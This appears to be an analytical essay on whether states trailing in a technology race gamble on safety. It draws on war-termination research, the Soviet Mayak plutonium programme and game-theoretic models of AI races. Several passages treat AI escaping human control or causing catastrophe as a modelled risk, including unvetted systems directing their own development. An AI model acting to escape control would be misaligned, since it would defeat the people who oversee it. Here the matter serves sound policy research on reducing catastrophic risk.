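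The result at the extremes is the most valuable evidence, because gambling should produce more great successes as well as more disasters. But a leader who refuses to compromise for any reason, such as stubbornness or sincere belief in the cause, will also tend to end with victory or defeat, because those are the only outcomes left.

Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, gives reason to doubt that a leader who inherits a war is safe. When a war goes badly, culpable leaders are more likely to face coup attempts from outside the ruling coalition, while leaders who are not culpable are more likely to face them from within it. A new leader may therefore have little to fear from the public for ending a war but still be in danger from colleagues.

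Together, these studies give good reason to think that leaders' personal prospects influence when they fight and when they stop. They provide much less evidence on whether a losing leader will choose a plan with a worse average result because its possible results vary more. Almost none of them measures that choice, since doing so would require knowing what alternatives each leader had and how likely the leader thought each was to succeed.

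### Prospect theory as a rival explanation

Losing leaders might also gamble because people in general tend to take risks to avoid a certain loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979, based on simple choices like two they gave to 95 people. Given a choice between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, 80% chose the certain gain. When the same sums were losses, 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200. They preferred the gamble even though their jobs didn't depend on the result.

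According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they already have. Each further loss hurts less than the one before, so losing 4,000 feels only slightly worse than losing 3,000, while losing nothing feels much better than either. A small chance of losing nothing therefore outweighs a larger chance of losing 4,000 instead of 3,000. People also give extra weight to certain outcomes, which makes a certain loss especially unattractive.

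The curve in prospect theory looks much like the S-shaped curve in Goemans and Fey's model, but it bends at the reference point rather than at the result a leader needs to keep a majority.

The reference point of a government at war is often unclear. At the end of 1916 Germany held most of Belgium and a large area of Poland. Prospect theory would predict caution if Germany's leaders compared this position with the borders of 1914, but a gamble if they compared it with the victory they had promised. Goemans and Fey complain that scholars of international relations have struggled to specify the reference point in advance. If scholars choose it after they know what the leader did, the theory can fit almost any decision.

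Better evidence would come from cases where the two accounts predict different behavior. For instance, a credible offer of safe exile makes defeat less dangerous for a losing leader but leaves the country's losses unchanged. A leader who then settles was probably worried about personal survival, while one who still fights on may be unable to accept the loss itself.

A new leader from the same party as the one who started the war inherits the blame, but has less personal attachment to the original decision. If such successors fight on as stubbornly as their predecessors, while successors from the opposition settle, then blame is a better explanation than attachment. Croco counts politically connected successors as culpable, but the overall result could still come mainly from leaders who started their own wars.

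Khomeini's decision counts somewhat against a purely psychological account, because he accepted a certain and painful loss after eight years of war. So do the German records, because the people making the decision talked so much about taxes, socialism and the monarchy. But leaders can fear for their position and hate losing at the same time, and both motives make them more likely to gamble. Laboratory experiments can separate the two motives more clearly, though with far lower stakes.

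### The Soviet race for plutonium

In the late 1940s the Soviet Union trailed in a technology race and accepted terrible harm to catch up. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Workers, many of them prisoners, built a reactor and a plutonium plant in the southern Urals, at the site now called Mayak. The reactor started in June 1948.

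By January 1949 corrosion had damaged the tubes that held the uranium fuel, and the engineers had to empty the reactor. The Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to throw the fuel away and start again. The managers therefore had workers remove tens of thousands of pieces of fuel, by methods that exposed the workers to severe radiation, so that the reactor could reuse the undamaged ones. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, helped sort the pieces. The reactor's workers received an average dose of almost one sievert that year, more than forty times today's usual annual limit for nuclear workers.

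The plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream used for drinking, fishing and watering their animals. Nobody warned the roughly 28,000 people who lived along the river, and later studies found higher rates of leukaemia and other cancers among those with higher doses. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using plutonium from Mayak.

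This case shows that a trailing state may sacrifice safety for speed when it believes its security is at stake, but it was not much of a gamble for resurrection. Stalin was in no danger of losing office, and much of the harm was an expected result of working quickly rather than the result of a long-odds bet that failed. People with no say in the decision suffered nearly all of the harm. Stalin and Beria risked little themselves, so even a modest gain in time was worth it to them.

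Being behind was not the only cause either. The United States was ahead, but its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the mid-1940s. Hanford's workers received much lower doses than those at Mayak, though secrecy and haste affected both programmes. The damage at Mayak was also local, falling on the site's workers and on villages in the Urals, far from the people in Moscow who had given the orders.

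## When does falling behind in an AI race make cutting safety worthwhile?

A state that falls behind in a technology race can gamble by cutting corners on safety, give up, or wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models this choice. In the model, a trailing state cuts corners when it badly wants to avoid defeat and is close enough behind to have some chance of winning with what it already has. It gives up if it has almost no chance, and it often becomes more careful if it draws level.

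### Deploying early or waiting

Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, which would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. At the end of each turn, a state below level 3 moves up one level with a fixed probability, α, whatever its rival does. In a race with a trailing state, that state starts at level 1 and its rival at level 2.

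Every turn, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can deploy a level-2 version or a level-1 version, which it understands better. Below level 3, deployment can lead to victory, a disaster that harms both states, or a harmless failure that lets the race continue.

The chance of disaster depends on how close a version is to the limit of the state's knowledge. It is δ₀ for the most powerful version the state can build and a smaller δ₁ for a version one level below that. The chance of harmless failure depends on the version's power, and is σ₁ for level 1 and a smaller σ₂ for level 2. If both states deploy in the same turn, the more powerful version gets the first chance to win, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally powerful. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and risks neither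 failure nor disaster, so waiting takes the place of vetting in this model.

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. As in the earlier formula, e measures how bad defeat is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe keep it below 1, so a disaster is always worse than defeat and a losing state still has something to lose. The value of e depends on who the rival is. They think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

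### The last chance

Consider a state at level 1 that has one last chance to act before its rival wins. Doing nothing costs it e. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and with probability σ₁ it fails harmlessly and then loses anyway. It should deploy when

$$\delta_0 + \sigma_1 e < e, \quad\text{so}\quad e\,(1-\sigma_1) > \delta_0$$

This condition is the earlier tolerable-risk inequality in different symbols. The chance of catastrophe, d, is δ₀, and the chance of winning, p, is 1 − σ₁ − δ₀, which is what remains after subtracting the chances of harmless failure and catastrophe.

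The paper charts its main result with δ₀ at 11%, δ₁ at 1%, σ₂ at 75% and α at 1%. The model also requires that a more powerful version always has a better chance of winning, which leaves σ₁ somewhere between 85% and 89%. At 86%, a single attempt has these odds, provided the rival doesn't end the race first:

| Position and choice | Victory | Disaster | Harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, deploys the best it has | 3% | 11% | 86% |
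| Caught up, deploys a level-1 version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Caught up, deploys a level-2 version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

With those odds, the last chance is worth taking only if defeat is at least 79% as bad as disaster (0.11 divided by 0.14). Even at the most favourable σ₁ consistent with the chart, the trailing state wins less than 4% of the time, and the gamble is worthwhile only if defeat is more than 73% as bad as disaster. So the laggard described as "capable" in this example has little chance of winning, and it takes the gamble because it regards defeat as nearly as bad as disaster.

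### Hopeless, capable and level

Usually a state has more than one chance. The trailing state might catch up later, or the leading state's own attempts might fail. Proposition 2 in the paper shows that the same quantity, e(1 − σ₁), still determines what happens:

| Value of e(1 − σ₁) | What the states do | When disaster is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2δ₁ | Neither deploys before mastering the technology | Never, as the risk is zero |
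| Between 2δ₁ and a threshold, τ | The trailing state holds back unless it catches up | After it catches up |
| Above τ | The trailing state deploys at once | While it is behind |

The proof assumes that δ₁ is low, δ₀ is neither very low nor very high, and progress is either slow or fast. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the same pattern appears more widely in the paper's numerical checks.

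The lower boundary comes from the choice facing two states that are level in the race. If both wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so the average loss from waiting is e/2. Deploying the safer version once adds a δ₁ chance of disaster and settles the race with probability 1 − σ₁. Deploying is worthwhile when (1 − σ₁)e/2 exceeds δ₁, and doubling both sides gives the boundary in the table.

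The upper boundary is close to the last-chance rule. With σ₁ at 86%, solving the whole game raises the cost of defeat at which the trailing state gambles from 0.786 to only 0.793. Almost every turn is a last chance for the trailing state because the leading state is already deploying its safer version every turn, with a 13% chance of winning each time, while the trailing state has a 1% chance per turn of catching up.

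If the cost of defeat is 0.9, the same calculation gives these results for the race as a whole:

| How the race ends | Trailing state holds back | Trailing state deploys every turn | Trailing state has already caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 6.7% | 40.7% | 6.8% |
| Trailing state wins | 2.5% | 11.4% | 46.6% |
| Leading state wins | 90.7% | 47.9% | 46.6% |

Deploying raises the trailing state's chance of victory by about 9 percentage points and the chance of disaster for both sides by 34. A single attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster, but the risk accumulates because failed attempts are harmless and the state keeps trying. A real state might learn from a failed attempt, or its rival might stop it, and either would lower the total risk.

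A state that catches up is more careful for two reasons, even if its leaders are as hostile as before. It can get the same performance at a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%, and it now has an even chance of winning a race it was about to lose.

The middle row of Proposition 2 matters much less in this example. When defeat is moderately bad, the risk is usually 6.7% with a gap and 6.8% without one. A close race can therefore be more dangerous than an unequal one, but the difference is negligible at these settings, whereas the danger from a desperate state just behind is large.

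Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that both propositions still hold in versions of the model where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or where more than two states compete. The results are similar if no level of knowledge is completely safe. When the model allows several outcomes, they report the safest, so their risk figures are minimums.

### How much victory does a risk buy?

The trailing state's decision depends on how much its chance of winning rises for each extra point of catastrophe risk. The models differ greatly on this. In another example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a level-1 attempt fails harmlessly only half the time. If it also carries a 15% risk of disaster, it wins the remaining 35% of the time, and a state will take that bet even if defeat is only 30% as bad as disaster.

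The gamble is even more favorable to a trailing state in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. At one of the paper's settings, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. A trailing state with a 10% chance of winning if both pause can raise it to 33% by racing while its rival pauses. That 33% consists of a 28% chance of winning safely and a 5% chance of winning and causing a catastrophe.

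| Example | Extra chance of safe victory | Extra chance of catastrophe | Cost of defeat at which the gamble pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Not Guaranteed*, weak trailing technology | 3 points | 11 points | 0.79 |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed*, stronger trailing technology | 35 points | 15 points | 0.30 |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, winner takes all | 18 points | 5 points | 0.21 |

Nobody has measured this exchange rate for AI, and a different guess about it can turn a trailing state from cautious to reckless even if the state is no more hostile than before.

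The two papers also disagree about states with little chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, these states give up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state becomes more willing to race as it falls further behind. A state with an even chance of winning races only if the cost of defeat reaches 0.39, while a state with a 10% chance races once it reaches 0.21. The paper uses the term "Subversion" for this situation, where a leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and a trailing state races to overtake it.

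The disagreement comes from different assumptions about failed attempts. In the second model only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so an attempt that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to cause one. In the first model an attempt has the same δ₀ chance of disaster however unlikely it is to win, so a state with poor prospects takes the full risk for very little chance of success.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make an assumption closer to the second model's. In their model of two firms, the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm's capabilities have moved ahead of safety. In the more restrained of the two patterns of behaviour they examine, the leading firm eventually pauses, but the firm behind always goes at full speed until it catches up. This adds no risk, because the trailing firm's system is less capable than one that already exists.

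That may understate the danger from states that skip vetting. A less capable system that hasn't been properly tested can be more dangerous than a better one that has. But if a system must be near the frontier before it can escape human control, a state far behind could race without endangering anyone, so it wouldn't need to give up.

### When the leading state cuts the corners

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), the danger comes from the leading team. The symbol e comes from this model. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Safety levels run from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

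If both teams know that one leads by Δ, we can work out what each will do. When the leading team sets its safety at s, the trailing team can win only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Conceding is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays when

$$s - \Delta > s\,(1-e), \quad\text{so}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

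If its lead Δ is less than e, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that its rival has no reason to undercut. If its lead is at least e, it chooses full safety. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The trailing team would build at a safety level of 0.2, but it never gets the opportunity. The chance of disaster rises to 90% if the lead is 0.05 and falls to zero if the lead is 0.5.

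In this version, the trailing team causes the danger by staying close behind, even though it never gambles. The leading team would like to be safer but would lose if it were. It acts like a shop with low costs that keeps its price just low enough to make competing pointless.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives different results from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's because the two treat luck differently. In the first, the higher score always wins, so the leading team can eliminate its rival's chance by giving up some safety. In the second, a leading state can deploy a better system and still fail, which gives a state with a worse system a chance to win. We should therefore worry most about the leading state when luck matters little and the gap is small, and more about the state behind as luck plays a larger role.

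Weak teams do take big risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each team's safety level equals its capability divided by 1 + e, up to full safety. At e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.8. But the stronger team still wins, so a weak team's recklessness can cause a disaster only when its rival is even weaker.

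### Recklessness without a laggard

In two economic models from 2026, a race can become very risky even when no one is behind. Both concern firms, which may go out of business but don't fear conquest.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts a larger share to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. One possible reason is that a firm that stays out still faces the risks its rivals take. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

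Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race between three equal laboratories, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories compete, the race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen for their joint benefit, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a published scenario, so the useful result is Gan's explanation of the difference. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and each wants to arrive first. Averaged over the two orders in which one can remove these causes, the desire to arrive first explains about 65% of the extra risk.

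According to these models, a trailing state's position may have little to do with its decision to cut safety, because states that were level might have done the same. Showing that falling behind matters would require comparing the state's behavior with how it behaved, or would have behaved, in a tie.

### Finish lines, prizes and odds

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe regard their assumptions about how the race ends as crucial. They assume that one success wins everything for good, and that a state's chance of achieving it doesn't depend on how far ahead its rival is. In a race without a finish line, a trailing state has no last chance to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, firms earn profits continuously, and a firm that is behind today can earn more after catching up. Gan's laboratories do compete for a prize, but a laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals wins it only 55% of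 the time, so each rival keeps a chance of more than one in five without doing anything desperate.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also consider a race that ends when the trailing state gives up, although their model doesn't include this possibility. They expect corner-cutting on safety to be worst just before that point, when a little extra speed might decide whether the state stays in the race, so the shift from being able to compete to having no hope of winning would be especially dangerous.

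A state may also have other ways to compete. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with sabotage and pre-emptive strikes among their options. In the simplest version of the model, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. A state that can slow its rival has less need to gamble by cutting safety. The leading state may deploy early to end the race before a desperate rival causes a disaster. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race in which states hurry for a simpler reason, to win before the other does.

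The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* know all the odds. A real trailing state would know δ₀ least well, because it would need vetting to find out. In the earlier example, a state that put the danger of an attempt at 5% instead of 11%, but judged the chance of harmless failure correctly, would gamble once the harm from defeat reached 0.36 instead of 0.79. A state may also misjudge its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may concede.

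Finally, competing costs nothing in the model. A state exhausted by the race might deploy a risky system just to end it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe think this would be rare, and they found it hard to name a historical case in which research costs alone became unsustainable. High costs could just as well lead a trailing state to drop out early, which would make the race safer.

### Could a weaker, unvetted system overtake a better one?

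The weakest assumption in this argument is that the trailing state's inferior system has some chance of winning. If the trailing state is six months behind, then six months ago the leader had a system equivalent to the trailing state's current best. If that system could win the race, the leader could already have won with it. The trailing state therefore has a chance only if the leader failed with its own version or decided not to use it.

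Vetting is one reason a leading state might delay deploying a finished system. If it completes a system in January and tests it for four months, it deploys in May. A rival six months behind completes an equal system in July, which is too late even without testing. A rival three months behind could skip testing and deploy in April. A rival can therefore win by skipping vetting only if the leading state spends longer on vetting than the length of its lead. A leading state that foresees this can shorten its tests to just under three months, much like the leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

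Dropping safety research might also speed up development, but perhaps not by much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same scenario to two countries. A developer at full speed spends 50% of its computing power on making its systems more capable and 5% on safety, and it must quadruple its research computing to double its pace. Moving the whole safety share into capability research would therefore raise its pace by only about 5%. A follower would gain even less, because at the start 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and only the rest from its own research. A larger gain would have to come from skipping tests and delays, which take time more than computing power.

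Gan's model also separates catching up from overtaking. If the leader advances at speed v and the follower's own research at speed a, and borrowed ideas close a fraction k of the gap each month, the gap moves towards

$$G^* = \frac{v-a}{k}$$

The follower never passes a leader whose speed v is at least a, because the follower has less to borrow as the gap closes. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both have equally capable systems. The leader can therefore stay ahead while using less than 1% of its computing power for capability research.

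If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in 12 months. But even if the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues, the leader still finishes first after restarting. Overtaking would then be worth the risk only if the follower could turn a temporary lead into lasting power before the leader resumed. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would be more threatening, since it could catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months.

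Self-improving AI could help a trailing state if it lets unvetted systems direct their own development while its rival insists on human checks. It could also worsen that state's position. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, with the second half of the progress made in about the last 3. A state still six months behind would therefore be less than halfway through when the leader finished.

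A state that cannot win may still cause the catastrophe. Gan considers a leader that slows its research to a small fraction of full speed while the follower keeps racing with weaker safety work. The leader still finishes first, but the chance of catastrophe is 57%, with 33 percentage points coming from the follower's systems and 24 from the leader's. A trailing state that overestimates its chances of winning could therefore be as dangerous as one whose chances really are that good.

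## Does the gamble still make sense if an AI catastrophe spares no one?

A country that loses a war usually survives it, as Germany did after 1918. The worst AI catastrophe would kill everyone, including the people who took the gamble. A trailing state should therefore prefer even a bitter defeat to any serious risk of such a catastrophe.

The objection implies that e in the earlier formula must be small, because e is the harm from defeat as a fraction of the harm from catastrophe. Suppose defeat would do a country 30 units of harm, and gambling would give it a 20% chance of winning. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, e is 0.3 and the tolerable risk of catastrophe is 8.6%. If it would do 1,000 units, e is 0.03 and the tolerable risk falls to 0.6%.

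The objection is therefore strongest when the catastrophe is human extinction, but many writers define catastrophe more broadly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. A hundred million people is a little over 1% of humanity, and a government might think permanent foreign rule nearly as bad as losing them.

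### How bad would losing be?

The slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than death. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the same reasoning in an AI race. They fear that a state whose AI overcame nuclear deterrence would gain a "strategic monopoly" and have its rivals at its mercy. They compare its advantage to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs, and add that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. France lost Alsace-Lorraine in 1871 and got it back after the First World War, but nobody could reverse a defeat of this kind. That permanence is the best reason to put e close to 1.

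Hendrycks and his co-authors also point out that several states may reason this way at the same time. If two states each accept an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 19%, and with three states it is 27%.

A slogan is weak evidence of what officials would do, and this one had an equally famous opposite, "Better Red than dead". A Cold War government could also threaten to fight and hope it never had to, whereas a state that deploys an unvetted system runs the risk immediately. The Cuban missile crisis, which Rendall and colleagues mention, is better evidence. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. American leaders ran that risk to avoid something much milder than subjugation, since the missiles would not have left the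 United States at Soviet mercy. But they also worked hard to reduce the risk, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the American atomic bomb project, when scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him as saying it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If the bomb had offered a 10% chance of avoiding defeat, Compton's limit would imply that extinction was more than 30,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. Germany had already surrendered by the first test in July 1945, so nobody had to choose between risking extinction and accepting a Nazi victory.

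Katzke and Futerman think states are unlikely to share Compton's view. They assume, as many scholars of international relations do, that a state puts its own survival first and treats being at an enemy's mercy as no better than extinction. In their example, the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it held back, there would be a 20% chance that China built superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considered those two outcomes equally bad would choose the 10% risk.

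The example depends on that equal rating. Suppose China's system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, and Chinese dominance counted as a loss of e. Building would then be better only if e were above about 0.44.

The leading state's declared plans for using its advantage also affect e. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of using AI to give democracies "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They think such statements give Russia and China good reason to fear for their security.

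Fearon thinks nuclear-armed states have much less to fear. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that advanced AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so even a superintelligent system could not give its owner reliable odds. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in large lakes, where the forces that hunt them cannot reach. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into the country.

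North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure has not made it stop developing them. If a state that far behind can keep its independence, China or Russia could presumably lose an AI race and keep theirs. They might still lose influence, trade and some disputed territory.

If Fearon is right, e is low for a nuclear-armed trailing state. With a 20% win chance, reducing e from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the tolerable risk from 20% to 2.2%. The win chance would fall as well, because the trailing state could not gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed leader either.

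Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other reasons to doubt that one state could dominate the rest. AI may improve in many small steps, in which case a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not a close rival. A trailing state might also stay close by stealing the leader's models, since current security cannot stop a capable government from doing so.

Fearon's argument does not apply to states that have no nuclear weapons, or only a few that an enemy could find. He also makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he does not expect such AI. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. But for states with large and well-hidden arsenals, Fearon's case seems stronger, because an attacker must be nearly certain of success and a defender has many ways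 to create doubt.

But a leader acts on his beliefs, so one who expects subjugation will accept the same risks whether or not he is right. The volume's editors accept that Fearon may be right but still worry about how states will behave if they think otherwise.

### What if the rival causes the catastrophe anyway?

A state may also gamble because holding back would not protect it from a catastrophe that its rival's AI caused. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that could each deploy a very powerful AI. The one that deploys first is the leader, the other is the follower, and their payoffs are:

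$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower} = S\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

V is the value of controlling the AI, S is the follower's share of that value, and π is the chance that the AI is safe. D is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, and I is what the leader spends to deploy.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe.

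For example, suppose V is 10, D is 20, I is 1 and S is 0, with a 50% chance that the AI is safe. The expected payoff from leading is 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, and the expected payoff from following is −10. If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, these would be −996 and −1,000, so leading would still be better by 4.

Tan calls this the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if AI had never arrived. With these numbers, the region runs from V = 2, above which leading is better than following, to V = 22, above which leading is better than if AI had never arrived. If D doubles to 40, the upper limit rises to 42 and the lower limit stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

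Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so waiting is worth about zero instead of −10. With the same numbers, a state would strike first only if victory were worth more than 22, and that threshold rises as war becomes more destructive.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the state does not. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −6 or −10. Tan leaves out this possibility because the model describes a race already under way. An earlier RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon covers states that have not yet begun to race, in which case the prospect of a severe enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable.

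Tan's basic result also requires the rival's system to be exactly as dangerous as the state's own. Suppose the state's own system still has a 50% chance of being safe, but the rival's may differ:

| Chance that the rival's AI is safe | Deploying first pays | Letting the rival deploy pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −6 | −14 |
| 50% | −6 | −10 |
| 70% | −6 | −6 |
| 90% | −6 | −2 |

If the rival, left alone, would take enough care to make its system 90% safe, waiting is better by 4. The size of the catastrophe also matters again. With D at 200 instead of 20, waiting is better if the rival's system is more than 52% safe.

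This is a serious problem for applying the model to a state gambling for resurrection, because that state is skipping tests that its rival may be carrying out. Tan considers unequal safety only for a state that thinks its own system is safer. Such a state has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the top row of the table, this premium doubles the advantage of deploying first, from 4 to 8. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by several heads of AI companies. The leaders of a trailing state could also persuade themselves that their rival was the reckless one.

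Tan also describes how a state that is behind might deploy early. If inspections show that a rival is years from success, a state can take its time over safety, but if they show that the rival is about to succeed, the state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

That is a gamble for resurrection, but Tan does not derive it from the equations, which treat the two states as alike. Suppose the laggard's system has a 30% chance of being safe and the rival's has 60%. The laggard would get −12 from deploying and −8 from waiting, so it should wait unless V is above about 23 instead of 10. Even this comparison overstates the case for deploying, because in the model the first state to deploy always wins if its system is safe, while a real laggard's weaker system might work safely and still not win.

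Fearon's argument weakens the pressure further. If nuclear deterrence let the follower keep 40% of the value in the original example, leading and following would both yield −8, so going first would bring no advantage.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster that humanity survives, would not slow the race, because it would only raise each state's estimate of D. That follows if the two states' systems are equally safe, but a trailing state that knew its own system was more dangerous than its rival's would have a stronger reason to wait.

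### Adding the rival's risk to the formula

Let r be the chance that the leading state causes a catastrophe after the trailing state accepts defeat. Accepting defeat then costs r + (1 − r)e, because either the catastrophe happens or the state suffers an ordinary defeat. Putting this in place of e gives

$$d^* = \frac{p\,[\,r + (1-r)\,e\,]}{(1-r)(1-e)}$$

With a win chance of 10% and e at 0.3, the results are:

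| Rival's risk (r) | Cost of accepting defeat | Tolerable risk (d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 4.3% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 18.6% |
| 80% | 0.86 | 61.4% |

A desperate gamble can make sense for the trailing state if its rival is very reckless, but not if the rival is only moderately careless. As r, the risk that the rival causes a catastrophe, approaches 100%, the trailing state faces the same disaster whatever it does, so gambling can hardly make its outcome worse.

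The formula assumes that winning would stop the rival from causing a catastrophe. If the rival's AI would be just as dangerous after the trailing state had won, r drops out and the tolerable risk goes back to 4.3%. In the cases where the rival destroys everything, it makes no difference who was ahead, so the trailing state should ignore those cases when deciding. A leader who cites the enemy's recklessness as a reason to gamble therefore has to explain how winning would stop the enemy from causing a catastrophe.

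### Leaders who doubt the danger

The prospect of a shared catastrophe deters only leaders who believe it could happen. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligent AI, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Leaders who underestimate the danger may take a gamble they would reject if they knew the true odds.

Disbelief in superintelligence can also prevent the gamble, because someone who thinks it is a fantasy has no reason to expect it to rescue a losing state. Rendall and colleagues note that the same complacency may make preventive war less likely. The dangerous combination is believing that superintelligence could rescue the state but not that it could cause a catastrophe.

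Expert disagreement makes it easier to hold both beliefs. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A leader who wanted reassurance could find it among the rest. Early success in controlling AI could also create false confidence. Rendall and colleagues see a precedent in nuclear weapons, since decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence could never fail.

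The number of states matters too, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five trailing states each have an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

### Is racing against a state's own interest?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat every army in the world would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Losing control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve too fast for rivals to respond, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.

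A state that raises its estimate of e must therefore also raise its estimate of d. Either effect could be larger. With a win chance of 10%, an increase in e from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the tolerable risk from 4.3% to 40%. If the catastrophe chance rose from 3% to 30% at the same time, the gamble would still be acceptable, but at 50% it would not. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

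They also argue that winning could ruin the winner. The few people who controlled a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign armies, and a democracy might not survive that. If victory brings a loss of 0.1 instead of 0, a state with a 10% chance of winning and e at 0.3 should accept a catastrophe risk of only 2.9%, down from 4.3%. Because citizens of a democracy have more freedom to lose than those of a dictatorship, this danger should worry a democracy more.

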